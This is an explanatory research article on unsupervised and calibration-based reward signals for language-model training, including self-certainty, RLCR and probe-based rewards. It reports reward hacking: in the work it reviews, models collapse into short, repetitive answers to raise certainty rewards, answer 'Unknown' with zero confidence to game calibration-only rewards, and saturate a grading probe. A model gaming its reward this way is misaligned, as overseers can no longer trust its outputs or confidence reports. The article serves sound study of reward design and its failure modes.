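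Self-certainty is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and it grows without limit as the probability of any token approaches zero. It therefore depends heavily on tokens that the model would almost never write. For example, if a vocabulary has four tokens and the most likely has a probability of 0.97, self-certainty is 2.1 when the other three have 0.01 each. It is 4.5 when they have 0.0299, 0.00005 and 0.00005, although the model is no more confident in its first choice.

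He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare this reward with several others:

| Reward | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average of KL(U ‖ p) over the answer's tokens | 0 to ∞ |
| Negative entropy | average of Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | −ln V to 0 |
| Log-probability | average of ln p for the tokens the model wrote | −∞ to 0 |
| Sequence probability | product of the probabilities of those tokens | 0 to 1 |
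| Probability gap | average difference between the two likeliest tokens | 0 to 1 |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common among several attempts, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |

Four of these rewards are bounded, but none is by itself a probability of being correct, because no calculation in the table uses a correct answer. If a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 80% of its attempts, "Sydney" wins the vote and gets a reward of 1. The sequence probability is the probability that the model writes that exact text, so a correct answer can have a low one simply because there are many ways to word it.

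### What Intuitor gained

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 maths problems without using the solutions. The model wrote seven answers to each problem. The method standardises the rewards within each group of seven, as Zhu and Wang did for their robot policy, so only differences between answers to the same problem affect training. The table compares the results, in percentages, with those of two other versions, one that rewards the most common answer and one that rewards correct answers.

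| Benchmark | Before training | Intuitor | Most common answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 41.6 | 29.9 | 34.1 |

Intuitor came close to training on correct answers in maths and did better on code, which none of the three versions had trained on.

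These gains don't require much new knowledge. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it often produced repetitive gibberish, so it probably learned mainly to write coherent solutions to problems already within its ability.

### Why the gains end

He and colleagues show that rewards of this kind sharpen the model's initial distribution, so answers that were already likely become more common. Whether this helps depends on how often those answers are correct.

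The early gains from sharpening depend on the model's confidence already tracking correctness. Suppose a model has two answers to each of 100 questions, one of them correct, and gives its preferred answer 60% of the time. If the preferred answer is correct on 70 questions, the model's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Complete sharpening makes the model always give its preferred answer, which raises accuracy to 70%, the most that sharpening can achieve. On the other 30 questions, accuracy falls from 40% to zero. If the preferred answer is correct on only 40 questions, complete sharpening lowers overall accuracy from 48% to 40%.

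He and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell with every method they tried. Sharpening alone would end in a plateau, but a model can also raise these rewards in ways unrelated to the question. For example, a model that answers "7" to everything always matches the majority vote. They found that when the collapse happened depended more on the initial model than on the training settings, and they use this timing as a quick test of how much a model would gain from training on correct answers. On small datasets the models didn't collapse, even when all their initially preferred answers were wrong, so these rewards may still be useful for adapting a model to a narrow set of problems.

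The results on code are similar. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, using each of four certainty rewards and, for comparison, a reward for passing tests. With negative entropy as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% after 30 training steps, slightly above the 15.4% that the test-based reward reached at step 100. Accuracy then levelled off or fell with all four certainty rewards. With self-certainty, it was down to 9.3% by step 200.

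| | Early in training | Step 100, rewarded for passing tests | Step 100, rewarded for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | about 7,300 | about 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 24.5 | 30.6 to 36.2 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017 to 0.030 |

The models had become more certain by writing short, repetitive answers with little reasoning. With the probability gap as the reward, the model also got worse at maths, and the share of competition problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105.

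Jin and colleagues also tried a short period of certainty training before training with tests, and found no significant benefit. Unlike He and colleagues, they found that settings such as the number of attempts per problem and the sampling temperature clearly affected how fast the collapse happened. The two results are compatible if settings can delay the collapse but not prevent it. Jin and colleagues recommend using certainty rewards only early in training, if at all.

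### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another approach has the model write down a confidence along with its answer and rewards it for being both correct and calibrated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

which is the usual reward for a correct answer minus the squared error of the confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

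p·[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)·q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is therefore highest when q = p, where it equals p². This rises with p, so the reward still favors accurate answers. Suppose the model can choose between an answer that is correct with probability 0.6 and one that is correct with probability 0.3. If it reports these probabilities as its confidence, its expected reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. Claiming 100% confidence in the first would reduce its expected reward to 0.20.

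On hard questions, RLCR rewards improvements in accuracy less than the usual reward does. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the expected reward by 0.10 with the usual reward but by only 0.03 with RLCR. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases RLCR's expected reward by 0.17.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table gives the results on new questions of this kind and the average calibration error on six other datasets.

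| Training and source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, separate 7-billion-parameter classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

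With the correctness reward, the ECE equals the error rate and the stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.50, as would happen if the model claimed to be about 100% sure of every answer. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On maths problems, it reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from instructing the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model trained only for correctness, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

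An ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large. When the RLCR model gave several incompatible answers to a question from those datasets, its confidence scores for them often added up to more than 100%. The reward makes calibrated confidence optimal on the training questions, but it doesn't ensure calibration on other kinds of question.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

If the reward is calibration alone, −(q − c)², a model can get the maximum reward of 0 by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of at most −p(1 − p), which is negative unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong. A model that is right 99% of the time and states 99% confidence therefore has an expected reward of −0.0099, which is lower than the reward for being deliberately wrong.

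Adding a reward for correctness fixes this only if the penalty for miscalibration is small enough. With the log score in place of the squared error, the reward for a correct answer is 1 + ln q and the reward for a wrong one is ln(1 − q). The expected reward for honest reporting is

p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p).

This is negative when p is below about 0.65, so on any harder question an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns more. Such an answer earns 0 under all five rewards compared in the table.

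| Reward | Honest attempt, p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | −0.12 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Squared error alone | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Log score alone | −0.61 | −0.69 | −0.33 |

If a correct answer with stated confidence q earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q), a model that reports its confidence honestly (q = p) has an expected reward that rises with p wherever f(p) is greater than g(p). For RLCR, the difference f(q) − g(q) is 2q, which is never negative. For correctness plus log score, it is 1 + ln(q/(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below about 0.27. A larger bonus for correctness would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the logarithm has no lower bound. This is why Damani and colleagues require a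 bounded score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend the analysis to rewards in which the bonus for correctness depends on the stated confidence.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether models learn to exploit the faulty rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions after training with each reward.

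| Reward | Both needed paragraphs present | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error or log score alone | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

When either calibration score was the only reward, accuracy was almost zero on all four datasets. Models could exploit such a reward by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A model that does this on every question has an accuracy of zero, but also an ECE of zero and a perfect Brier score. A low calibration error for a language model therefore means little unless the model's accuracy is also reported.

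The faulty mixed rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, as the formulas predict. But an incentive to answer wrongly doesn't always lead to wrong answers. On one maths dataset, doubling the squared error barely changed accuracy, even on the hardest third of problems, where the model was right only about 32% of the time. On another, it reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. Tan and colleagues don't establish why the results differed.

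A reward can also satisfy the rule and still work badly. One that gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one always has a higher expected value when the model is more accurate, but on the second maths dataset it reduced accuracy on the easiest third of problems from 53% to 33%. When the model honestly reports a small chance p of being correct, its expected reward is only about p²/2, half of RLCR's, so a weak incentive to attempt difficult problems may be part of the reason.

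### Probes that detect false claims

A probe's score can also serve as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight language model from Google. They trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search.

One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another estimates the chance that each is false. When that estimate is high, the model must choose whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes estimate the chance that a retraction or a correction resolves the problem. The reward multiplies the relevant probe's estimate by ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic, so the reward is not a probability even if that probe is calibrated.

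With the probes choosing the best of 32 proposed responses to each suspect claim, the trained system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The 58 percentage points divide as follows:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with.
- 35 points came from inserting the retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which reduced false claims in the rest of the text.
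- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections themselves.

Much of this reduction doesn't depend on training with the probes' scores, since the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

Prasad and colleagues checked before training that the probes were calibrated on held-out data. After training, they tested the probes' errors and ranking, but not their calibration. Claims that the false-claim probe scored above 0.7 were false 85% of the time, though this threshold caught only 56% of false claims. They also ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. Choosing the best of 32 responses worked equally well with either set of activations, so the probes still ranked responses well.

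The training method may help explain why the probes kept working. During training, they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text, so the policy could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. The policy made 63.4 factual claims per text, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't avoid errors by claiming less. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still produce text that the probes score incorrectly. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic mistakes in its labels could affect both the rewards and the evaluation.

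Rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini as the reward model.

### Probes that grade against a rubric

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used probes to grade science answers against a list of criteria, such as whether the answer converts units correctly. Each probe is a linear classifier on the activations of a frozen Qwen3 model. For each criterion, the probe outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether the answer satisfies that criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these scores. The labels came from GPT-4o.

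The probes were trained with log loss, but positive cases were weighted differently from negative ones. Even a perfectly fitted probe's score would therefore not be the probability that a criterion is satisfied unless the odds were corrected for that weighting.

The table compares three of the reward models used to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy. Agreement measures how well the reward model matched GPT-4o's labels before training (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect). The final score is GPT-4o's grade for the trained policy on 100 new questions, on which the untrained policy scored 0.232.

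| Reward model | Agreement before training | Average reward late in training | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.643 |
| Probe on an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| 8-billion-parameter model answering in words | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.594 |

The policy still improved a great deal with either probe as the reward. In a blind comparison, a human annotator preferred the policy trained with the smaller probe on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained policy on 6. But the scores were far too high to read as probabilities. A calibrated probe's average reward should be close to the average grade, and the larger probe's average reward was almost twice the average grade. This comparison of rewards with grades is rough, because the rewards come from only eight questions with four answers each, and the final grades come from different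 questions. Class weighting can't plausibly explain a gap this large, since raising an average of 0.506 to 1.000 would take a weight of about 2,000.

The larger probe agreed better with the labels before training, but it led to a worse policy. Late in training it gave all four answers to each sampled question a reward above 0.95, with a typical spread of 0.0005, so the rewards contained little information about which answer was better. One answer from the resulting policy consisted partly of repeated formatting text and got a grade of 0.

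The differences between the final scores are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.573 to 0.708 for the smaller probe and 0.432 to 0.575 for the larger one, and they reflect only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. Still, the probes' agreement with labels before policy training didn't predict which one would produce the better policy. That is a reason to compare a probe's scores with fresh labels on the policy's own answers during training.
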